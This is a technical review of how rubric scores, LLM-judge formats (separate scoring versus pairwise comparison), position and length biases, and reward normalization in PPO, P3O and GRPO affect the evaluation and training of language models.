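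*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) suggests that rewards should account for the number of criteria, because prompts with long rubrics are typically harder. Greater length alone reduces the effect of chance on a weighted sum without changing its average. Suppose a response has an independent 50 percent chance of meeting each of several equally weighted criteria. It has a 17 percent chance of scoring at least 0.7 with 10 criteria, but only a 2 percent chance with 30. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore favor prompts with short rubrics, even though the average score is 0.5 for both lengths.

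Xie and colleagues made all rubrics the same length by rewriting each one as two mandatory criteria and four softer ones, with the same weights for every prompt. But the criteria themselves still depend on the prompt, so one set can be harder to meet than another.

### Penalties, clipping and changing weights

*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, allows negative scores because a wrong answer with invented details is worse than an unhelpful one. Other developers clip the score, replacing anything below 0 with 0. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) subtracts half a criterion's points for each error and then clips. With seven equal criteria, a response that meets one and gets six wrong would score (1 − 3) / 7 = −0.29, which becomes 0. A response that omits all seven also gets 0.

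Whether scores are clipped before or after averaging can also change which model ranks higher. Akyürek and colleagues clip only a model's average over all prompts, while the standard training reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* clips the score of every response. Suppose one model scores 0.6 and −0.4 on two prompts, and another scores 0.2 on both. The first model's average is 0.1, so it ranks below the second when only averages are clipped. Clipping each score first raises the −0.4 to 0 and the first model's average to 0.3, which ranks it above the second.

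Some methods change the weights instead. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) observes that rubrics list many things to include but few to avoid, which rewards padding. While grading, its judge raises the weight of each thing to avoid until the penalty at least equals what an answer could gain by adding content. If the judge picks new weights for every response, responses to the same prompt no longer share a scale. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the weights from the prompt and rubric alone and using them for all the responses.

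Weights can also change over time. Between stages of training, Fan and Yoon give more weight to the kinds of criteria the model misses most often. Suppose a response meets only the first of two criteria, each with a weight of 1, and scores 0.5. If the weights become 0.8 and 1.25, its score drops to 0.39, although the response and the criteria are the same. To find out whether the model has improved, a developer has to score its old and new responses with the same weights.

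### All-or-nothing groups of criteria

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious omission by meeting several easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this on 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the steps of a clinical protocol. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Similarly, *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, gives a penalty score for a whole dimension if a response breaks one strict criterion. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), by contrast, a response succeeds if it meets any one criterion, because the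 criteria describe alternative ways to help a student with challenging behavior.

Each rule suits its own kind of rubric, but the rules produce very different scores from the same verdicts. The table gives the average scores for responses of quality 0 judged on five equally weighted criteria, assuming that meeting one criterion doesn't affect the chance of meeting another.

| Rule | Five easy criteria (0.88 each) | Five hard criteria (0.27 each) |
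|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| All five required | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| Any one is enough | Over 0.999 | 0.79 |

In practice, a good response tends to meet many criteria together, so the rules differ less. The average also depends on how many criteria are required. Requiring ten easy criteria instead of five would lower it from 0.53 to 0.28.

All-or-nothing scoring also creates ties. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group and trained a model on the result, all eight responses to a prompt got the same reward in about two thirds of the batches.

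Grouping may still be a better measure within a prompt. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on the same medical criteria, changing only how the verdicts were combined, and tested it on separate criteria written by physicians. The model trained on the weighted sum scored 26.0, compared with 34.9 for grouped criteria and 36.7 when the judge gave one overall score. All three were below the untrained model's 54.1. The experiment supports combining criteria differently for medical training, but it doesn't test whether a 0.5 on one prompt is as good as a 0.5 on another.

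The scores in *MatrixReward* (2026) are by design not comparable across rubrics. Each score measures how close a response comes to the best and worst values that any response to the same prompt achieved on each criterion. A response that has the best value on every criterion scores 1 even if all the responses are poor.

### A rubric for each answer

With one rubric per prompt, all the responses to that prompt still share a context, but *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) writes a new rubric for every answer. One model reads the question and answer, produces about eight dimensions, such as clarity or correct calculation, and describes what each score from 0 to 5 would mean for that answer. A second model takes one dimension at a time, scores the answer, explains the score and rewrites the answer to improve it.

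To see how much the rubrics depend on the answer, the researchers took 180 questions with three to five answers each and compared the words in the rubrics' dimension names. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two rubrics use the same set of words and 1 when they share none. The average distance between rubrics for different answers to the same question was 0.37. The distance was only 0.09 between two rubrics that were each written from the question alone.

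The measure covers only the dimension names, so it would miss a rubric that became stricter but kept the same dimensions, and it would count a synonym as a change. The experiment also didn't generate two rubrics for the same answer, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.37 is random variation.

The argument for tailoring a rubric to each answer is that it can cover the faults the answer actually has. Human raters compared CriticGen's tailored rubrics with a fixed checklist of nine dimensions on 240 question-answer pairs. On a five-point scale, they rated the tailored rubrics higher for relevance (3.97 against 3.33) and for coverage of the important faults (4.24 against 4.03). But the checklist was the same for every question, so the advantage may come from fitting the rubric to the question rather than to the answer. The natural comparison is with a rubric written for each question and used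 for all its answers, but the raters didn't see one.

The scores can rank two answers wrongly even if each rubric suits its answer perfectly. The table shows the scores two answers would get on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Correct arithmetic | 5 | 4 |
| Treatment of negative values | 1 | 1 |
| Consistent reasoning | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the rubric for answer 1 contains the first three dimensions, and answer 1 averages 3.33 on them. The rubric for answer 2 replaces the negative values dimension with consistent reasoning, and answer 2 averages 4.0. Answer 2 gets the higher score, although answer 1 is at least as good on every dimension and averages 3.5 across all four, compared with 3.25 for answer 2.

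CriticGen's main use avoids this problem. Du and colleagues scored the original answer and its rewritten version under the same dimension, and found that 73 percent of answers improved and 7 percent got worse. This comparison is narrow, because a dimension that targets a fault in the original may not detect a new fault that the rewriting introduced elsewhere.

### The principles that DeepSeek's reward model samples

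*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Each time it scores, the model reads the prompt and all the responses together, writes its own criteria, called principles, critiques the responses against them and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. All the responses in one sample therefore share the same principles.

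The developer can repeat this several times. Every sample has new principles, and a response's final score is the sum of its scores. Suppose three samples give these results:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| Response B | 3 | 8 | 7 | 18 |

The lenient principles in sample 2 raised both scores, so they don't affect A's lead of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Differences in scale don't cancel this way. If sample 3 had given A a 2 and B a 9, that 7-point gap would have outweighed the other two samples. Totals also grow with the number of samples, so a total from eight samples can be compared with one from 32 only after each is divided by its number of samples.

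Liu and colleagues tested how often the model picked the best response on four benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 67.9 percent with one sample to 71.0 percent with 32. It reached 72.8 percent when a second reward model rated the principles and critiques and kept the better half of the samples. This filter keeps or drops whole samples, so the responses within each sample still share the same principles.

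Responses don't share the same principles if the developer submits each one separately, because the model then writes principles with only that response in its context. Taking more samples averages out random differences between the principles, but not consistent ones, such as a tendency to write principles about sources whenever a response cites many.

One of the experiments tests such scores directly on ReaLMistake, an error-detection benchmark with a single response to each query, so every response gets its own principles. Performance is measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a sound response scores higher than a faulty one. Guessing would give 50 percent. DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.2 percent with one sample and 74.4 percent with eight, compared with 69.3 percent for a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same language model. Scores based on different principles were therefore still partly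 comparable. However, the principles may not explain DeepSeek-GRM's advantage, because its training included single responses labeled correct or incorrect and the Bradley-Terry model's did not.

### Ranking answers that had different rubrics

The simplest way to compare two answers to the same prompt is to score both again under one rubric. That rubric can combine the two tailored ones, with duplicates removed, as in the table with four dimensions. If a third answer adds a new dimension, the developer has to score the first two on it as well.

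A shared rubric can also be based on the responses without being specific to any of them. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a language model reads several responses in order of quality, notes what makes the better ones better, and turns each observation into a principle that could apply to any response. Liu and colleagues suggest writing principles in advance and storing them, which would let a developer use one set in many separate calls. Another judge could use them too. When GPT-4o received principles that DeepSeek-GRM had written, its accuracy rose from 76.1 to 78.1 percent on one set of comparisons and from 56.0 to 58.3 percent on another.

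Combining rubrics rarely works across prompts, because a criterion about a bank's liquidity ratio doesn't help in judging an answer about a merger. Comparing scores for the two answers requires criteria that suit both. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets, applies 93 criteria to every task and another 36 only where they are relevant. The 93 carry 77 percent of the weight when all the criteria apply. When one of the 36 doesn't apply, its weight goes to the remaining criteria in its category, which can make that category easier or harder. A score based only on the 93 would at least use the same criteria for every spreadsheet.

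Reviewers can apply different standards even when they answer the same questions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) points out that a 6 may mean "good for this area" to one group of reviewers and "good enough for the conference" to another. It suggests linking the groups through papers that both have scored or reviewers who work in both.

If rubrics share no criteria, people could rate a sample of responses to every prompt on a common scale, and the developer could match each rubric's scores to those ratings. This would be expensive. PRBench's 1,100 rubrics would need about 44,000 ratings if each needed about 40 rated responses, the number below which the separate corrections described earlier became unreliable. Using shared criteria is cheaper, because a developer can estimate each criterion's difficulty from responses to many prompts at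 once.

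## Does comparing responses directly avoid the problem?

Pairwise judging seems to avoid these difficulties because the judge reads both responses under the same prompt and criteria. A lenient rubric or a generous example adds the same offset to both, so neither gains an advantage. The judge also doesn't need a fixed standard for a score of 7.

Pairwise judging removes score offsets that come from the instructions and examples, because both responses share them. But it adds effects from the order of the responses and from each one having the other in its context.

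### A judge that correlates well and chooses badly

The case for pairwise judging is strongest where separate scores are bad at choosing among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 after both sets were centered on their averages for each prompt.

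Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation therefore splits into two parts:

overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × (correlation of prompt averages) + √(0.26 × 0.19) × (within-prompt correlation)

The second part is 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06. A judge that tracked the prompt averages equally well but couldn't distinguish at all between responses to the same prompt would still reach 0.41.

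For best-of-n selection, Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement the judge delivered:

gain captured = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over prompts. GPT-5 captured 21.0 percent of the gain and picked the best response 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

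Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and tied on 66.5 percent of pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 16.1 percent for the reference scores. Across five judges, calibration that kept higher scores above lower ones raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but barely changed the gain captured.

The gain captured with separate scores varied widely by judge, from 18.6 percent for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4 percent for GPT-5.2 on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

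### What direct comparison recovered

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs, allowing ties. The table compares its answers with the separate scores for the same pairs.

| | Separate scores | Pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties excluded | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
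| Gain captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When the judge scored responses separately, it gave both the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one. When it saw both responses together, it picked a winner in 97.9 percent of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent. The judge could therefore often tell apart responses that it had scored equally.

The results are inflated because 500 of the pairs were controls that matched an ordinary response with a deliberately unhelpful one. If both formats got all 500 right, removing them would lower agreement (counting ties as half) to roughly 79 percent for pairwise verdicts and 57 percent for separate scores, so pairwise verdicts would still have the advantage. The controls inflate the gain captured more than they inflate agreement, because the gain measure gives extra weight to pairs with large differences in quality.

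Choosing between two responses is also easier than choosing among four. When Landesberg combined the available verdicts for sets of four, the gain captured rose from 20.7 to 51.3 percent, but almost none of the prompts had verdicts for all six possible pairs. In a smaller test with all six, pairwise verdicts did worse than separate scores. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3 percent of the gain with pairwise verdicts and 26.2 percent with separate scores on 100 prompts. For GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 68.6 and 79.8 percent. The pairwise comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

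These samples are small. GPT-5's separate scores also captured far more of the gain here than in the main experiment, so the two tests probably differ in more than the number of comparisons. Still, the results show that a benefit in matched pairs may not carry over to best-of-4 selection.

### Separate scores with fewer ties

If ties are the main weakness of separate scores, a developer can try to break them without comparing responses. Landesberg found that averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 percent on a 500-prompt sample. But accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent, so averaging broke many of the ties in favor of a worse response.

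Finer scores worked better in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked language models to measure fear in survey answers about immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. The models either scored each text from 1 to 9 or compared texts in pairs, and the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the comparisons. They judged the results against scores fitted to human comparisons.

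The models' printed scores clustered around a few numbers. For example, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. Pairwise judging did better than these scores, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. The table shows the results for the largest Qwen model with five examples in its prompt.

| Texts | Rank correlation, pairwise | Rank correlation, weighted scores | Typical error, pairwise | Typical error, weighted scores |
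|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The weighted scores ranked the texts better in all three datasets, but the pairwise method came closer to the human values in two of them. A researcher who only needs the order could use weighted scores and skip the pairwise comparisons.

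However, all the texts in each dataset had the same question and instructions, so offsets between prompts could not affect either format. Comparisons also linked all the texts, unlike the responses in ordinary preference data.

Whether direct comparison helps also depends on the judge's ability. Wang and colleagues, in their study of the most likely score and the weighted average, also tested both formats on RewardBench. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 90.5 percent when it picked between two responses and 88.0 percent when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3 percent compared with 74.2 percent. The researchers believe that only a fairly powerful judge can use the extra information from seeing both responses.

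### When comparison amplifies a bias

Seeing two responses together makes small differences more noticeable, including ones that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that followed all their formatting instructions and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without breaking those instructions. They then asked four judges to consider only the formatting. The judges gave the original and rewritten versions the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent when comparing them directly.

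The researchers also rewrote MT-Bench answers that a judge had ranked lower. The rewrites changed the judge's preference in about 35 percent of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9 percent of cases when it scored each answer separately. The researchers had combined the pairwise verdicts from both orders of presenting the answers, so position bias can't explain the difference.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Landesberg's, because a tie was the correct answer in the formatting test, whereas one response was better in most of Landesberg's pairs. A scorer that gives nearly everything the same score will be largely unaffected by irrelevant changes, but it will also miss real differences in quality. The 9 percent figure may therefore partly reflect scores that barely changed from one response to another. MT-Bench has no objective standard for checking answers, so some of the rewritten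 ones may also have been better than the originals.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when two OpenAI judges scored pairs of responses separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges still picked winners in direct comparisons, but on many questions with almost no gap in scores, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated.

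*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on ordinary and adversarial pairs. In each adversarial pair, the worse response looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, pairwise | Adversarial pairs, separate scores | Adversarial pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
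| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

The researchers conclude that pairwise judging helps with ordinary responses but amplifies bias with deceptive ones. However, they used printed scores for the ordinary pairs and probability-weighted scores for the adversarial ones. Separate scoring did worse than pairwise judging on the ordinary pairs, where ties were likely to hurt it most, so part of the contrast may come from how the researchers extracted the scores.

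They also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the response it went on to choose. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyze each response alone, then gives it both analyses for the comparison. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68.0 to 78.1 percent, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2 to 64.1 percent.

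### Rubrics and preferences in legal work

Human evaluators can also either score responses or compare them directly. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

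The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher quality level in 66.9 percent of comparisons. That answer got the higher rubric score 54.2 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. When the researchers pooled all the judgments on a task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Pooling widens the gap between the methods because each task had about 17 verdicts on each pair of quality levels, and the majority of 17 verdicts is right much more often than a single lawyer's verdict.

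Differences between rubrics can't explain the result, because all the answers to a task were scored with the same rubric. The rubrics often failed to distinguish between the answers, and about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

However, length explains much of the lawyers' success. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker ones to be longer instead and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66 percent of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the comparisons would be at about 56 percent, close to the rubrics' 54.2 percent, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. Thorough legal work may also need more words, so some of the length effect may not be bias.

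The experiment changed both how many answers the lawyers saw and whether they followed a rubric. Asking them to give each answer an overall score without a rubric would have separated the two effects. The results support asking lawyers which answer they prefer instead of having them score answers with these particular rubrics, but they don't show that comparing answers generally works better than scoring each one separately.

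### The effect of position

A judge may favor a response because of where it appears. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, add this preference to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(the first response wins) = σ(Δ + β)

where Δ is the first response's lead in quality and β is the advantage of coming first. Suppose β is 0.5 and response A is better than response B by 0.3. A then wins 69 percent of the time when it comes first and 45 percent when it comes second. In log-odds these are 0.8 and −0.2, which average 0.3, the true difference. Judging both orders therefore removes the position effect as long as it is the same in each.

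A developer who keeps only the verdicts loses much of this information, because two contradictory verdicts look like a tie. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, combining the verdicts from the two orders gave 56.7 percent accuracy. Averaging the judge's probabilities before picking the winner raised it to 73.1 percent.

Position effects can be large when responses are similar. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, all about a tenth of the article's length. When the judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times for 24 to 53 percent of the pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they more often favored the summary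 next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after.

The direction and size of the order effect also vary by judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted comparisons of news summaries in which the result depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 cases, with 68 favoring the second position and 38 the first, so the same correction can't work for both judges.

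Zarei and colleagues allowed the judge to call two summaries equal and had it consider each criterion before deciding, which reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. This doesn't always produce a winner, because the judge can call the summaries equal in both orders.

Verdicts that change with the order of the responses are often little better than guesses. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the judges' initial verdicts matched the reference on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs with stable verdicts, but on only 47 to 51 percent of the others.

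How much the order of presentation matters depends on the decision. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) compared model judges' rankings of 200 school texts with a ranking based on teachers' judgments. When the order changed, Gemma-3-4B's verdict stayed the same in only 22 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Most of the changed verdicts involved texts of similar difficulty, where a mistake moves a text only a few places in the ranking. Best-of-n selection among similar drafts has no easy pairs to make up for such mistakes.

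### What the verdicts can't provide

A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. In the running example, the better response to prompt A has an 88 percent chance of beating its rival, and the better response to prompt B has a 62 percent chance. A filter that required a win rate of 75 percent would keep the first and reject the second, even if the second is just as good and faces a stronger rival.

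Bradley-Terry scores account for the strength of opponents within a tournament, but they don't share a zero point across tournaments. Arnaudo and colleagues, for example, set the average score in each tournament to zero, so a response that scores 1 could be worse than one that scores −1 in a tournament with stronger entries. Putting both scores on the same scale requires shared criteria, as in Rubric-Calibrated Preferences, or comparisons between responses to different prompts.

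Sometimes no set of scores fits even one tournament exactly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. Xing proves that Bradley-Terry scores can fit a set of comparisons exactly only if the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero. Here the log-odds of each win are 0.847, so they add up to 2.54. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, which implies a 50 percent chance of either response winning in every pair.

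The result also depends on which comparisons the developer makes. If the developer compares only A with B and B with C, A ranks first, but if the developer compares only B with C and C with A, B ranks first. The scores fit the comparisons perfectly in both cases.

Such cycles seem uncommon. In votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena, Xing found that 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, compared with the 2.5 percent expected from noise. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7 percent of the sets of three summaries for which the judge gave stable verdicts on every pair. In the worst cases, though, only 117 to 161 of 800 sets met that condition. Brocai and Becker found essentially no strict cycles. Most of the inconsistencies they found involved ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Such results can be reasonable, because two differences too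 small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

Comparing responses also takes more calls to the judge. Scoring 16 responses separately takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240. A developer can reduce the number of calls by comparing only some of the pairs. With *d* comparisons for each of *n* items, Arnaudo and colleagues need *dn*/2 calls, so 200 items with ten comparisons each take 1,000 calls instead of the 19,900 needed to compare every pair once. A new item must still be compared with several old ones before it has a useful score.

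### Choosing a format

The best format depends on the decision, as well as on the judge and the responses.

| Decision | Suitable format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two similar drafts | Pairwise, in both orders, with a capable judge | Separate scores often tie |
| Choosing among many drafts | Weighted separate scores, then comparisons among the leaders | Comparing every pair is expensive |
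| Ranking models that answered the same prompts | Either, with the same opponents for every model | Differences between prompts are shared |
| Filtering a pool of prompts or applying a fixed threshold | Separate scores checked against an outside standard | Verdicts within prompts don't link the prompts |
| Judging responses that may be written to impress the judge | Separate scores, or separate analysis before a comparison | Direct comparison can amplify superficial differences |

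Before choosing between separate scoring and direct comparison, a developer can test both on the same responses, with the same judge, criteria and amount of compute. Comparing every pair of four responses in both orders takes 12 calls, so a fair test would score each response separately three times, or more if the comparisons use more tokens. Either both formats or neither should use the judge's probabilities, and both should count ties the same way.

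The test set should contain pairs of equal quality as well as pairs with small and large differences. Otherwise a judge can score well by always picking a winner or by rarely picking one. In some pairs, the weaker response should be longer or more confident, to show whether the judge relies on style.

As in a test of wording, the developer should repeat each run to measure noise. For one judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 2.9 percent of verdicts changed between runs at temperature 0. The outside standard should favor neither format. Objective checks are best where they exist. Where people have to judge, some should rate single responses and others should compare pairs. If they all compared pairs, a judge may score well because it shares the biases that comparison brings out in people.

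## What happens in training when contexts differ

Reinforcement learning uses scores to update the model. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't change what the model learns on average, though it can slow learning. If the offset differs between responses to the same prompt, it affects the update in the same way as a difference in quality.

### How a reward changes the policy

Training tries to raise the average reward of the policy, the model in training. This average is the sum over all responses of each one's probability *p*(*y* | *x*) times its reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The gradient of this average shows how to change the model's parameters to raise it fastest:

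gradient = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) × ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*), over responses drawn from the policy

The gradient ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*) is the direction in parameter space that makes response *y* more likely. Each training step samples a few responses from the model, multiplies each one's gradient by its reward, and moves the parameters along the average.

Adding an offset *c*(*x*) to the reward adds *c*(*x*) × (average of ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*)) to the expected gradient. That average is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total. The expected gradient therefore stays the same. For the same reason, a developer can subtract a baseline, which is any number that depends only on the prompt, from the reward.

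But training estimates each update from samples, and offsets make that estimate noisier. In the running example, suppose the policy produces each of the two responses to prompt B half the time, and increasing a single parameter makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The directions are then +0.5 and −0.5.

| Scores for prompt B | Update if the first response is drawn | Update if the second is drawn | Average | Standard deviation |
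|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.5 | +1.00 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4.0 and 3.5 (offset of 2) | +2.00 | −1.75 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| 0.25 and −0.25 (average subtracted) | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

With the offset, training needs about 4.6 times as many samples to estimate the gradient equally well. Subtracting the average removes all the noise in this example, but not in general.

### When the model has to learn the baseline

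Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method for training on human preferences, uses a second network to predict the policy's reward. PPO subtracts this prediction, *V*(*x*), from the actual reward to get the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than expected.

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the second network then has to learn the arbitrary offsets too. If *V* starts at 1.75 for prompt B, the advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. Adding 2 to both scores raises the advantages to 2.25 and 1.75, so PPO increases the probability of whichever response it samples until *V* adjusts to the higher scores. The paper proves that two reward models that differ only by a prompt-dependent offset can lead PPO to different updates from the same starting point.

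In the simplest setting, these errors average out like any other offset. But PPO limits how much one update can change a response's probability, and it uses *V* partway through a response to assign credit to individual words. An inaccurate *V* can therefore affect the direction of training as well as its speed.

Their alternative, pairwise proximal policy optimization or P3O, draws two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards. Before it limits the size of the update, the gradient is the average of

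½ × [*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)] × ∇[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*)]

In P3O, any offset added to both scores cancels in the first bracket. The update for prompt B therefore depends on the gap of 0.5, whether the scores are 2.0 and 1.5 or 4.0 and 3.5.

The researchers tested P3O on summarizing forum posts and answering questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers won 57.0 percent of comparisons with PPO's and 69.3 percent with those of the model before reinforcement learning. But P3O also treats the whole response as one action, while PPO updates token by token, so the offsets may not explain its advantage. A direct test would have been to add artificial offsets to the rewards and retrain with both methods.

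### Group normalization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which also avoids the second network. The policy writes *G* responses to a prompt (64 in that paper), and the advantage of response *i* is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) / *s*

where *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this advantage. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the method suits reward models, since they usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question.

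The group's mean reward includes the response's own reward, which a baseline shouldn't depend on. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless because subtracting the group's mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other responses' rewards and multiplying by (*G* − 1)/*G*, where *G* is the number of responses. With eight responses, every update is 7/8 of its proper size, which a developer can offset with a slightly higher learning rate. With two responses, subtracting the mean gives half the P3O gradient.

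Dividing by *s* is a bigger change. In the running example, the centered scores are +1 and −1 for prompt A and +0.25 and −0.25 for prompt B. After the division, both prompts have advantages of +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that when a group has two responses, the division leaves only the sign of their difference. This would correct the scores if prompt B's context had compressed them, but it would exaggerate a small difference if B's responses really were closer in quality.

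### The case against dividing

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, almost all the answers to such questions get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the advantages. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but skips this division. In its experiments, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. But it also stops dividing by the length of each answer, which probably explains much of that result.

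Bay and Yearick work out the size of the effect. If *k* of *G* answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is

*s* = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*

For each question, the update moves the policy towards the average direction of the correct answers and away from that of the wrong ones. This update is multiplied by *s*, the standard deviation of the question's rewards, if training divides by the standard deviation, and by *s*² if it doesn't. With eight answers per question, a question that the model gets right once has 66 percent as much weight as one it gets right four times if training uses the division, and 44 percent as much if it doesn't. A question with eight correct answers, or none, has no effect in either case.

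Training without the division maximizes the average success rate. With the division and large groups, it maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*P*, where *P* is the success rate on a question. One extra percentage point then counts about 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 5 percent as at 50 percent. Bay and Yearick calculate from measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that the division raises extreme problems' share of the gradient from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

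Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. A developer may prefer progress on the hardest prompts, even if it slows average progress.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes a separate problem that dividing doesn't fix. If a model answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time, a correct answer has a true advantage of 0.05 before any division. But a group of eight with at least one wrong answer has an average of at most 0.875, so each correct answer in it gets an advantage of at least 0.125. Groups with no wrong answers balance this out because their correct answers get an advantage of zero, but some methods discard those groups.

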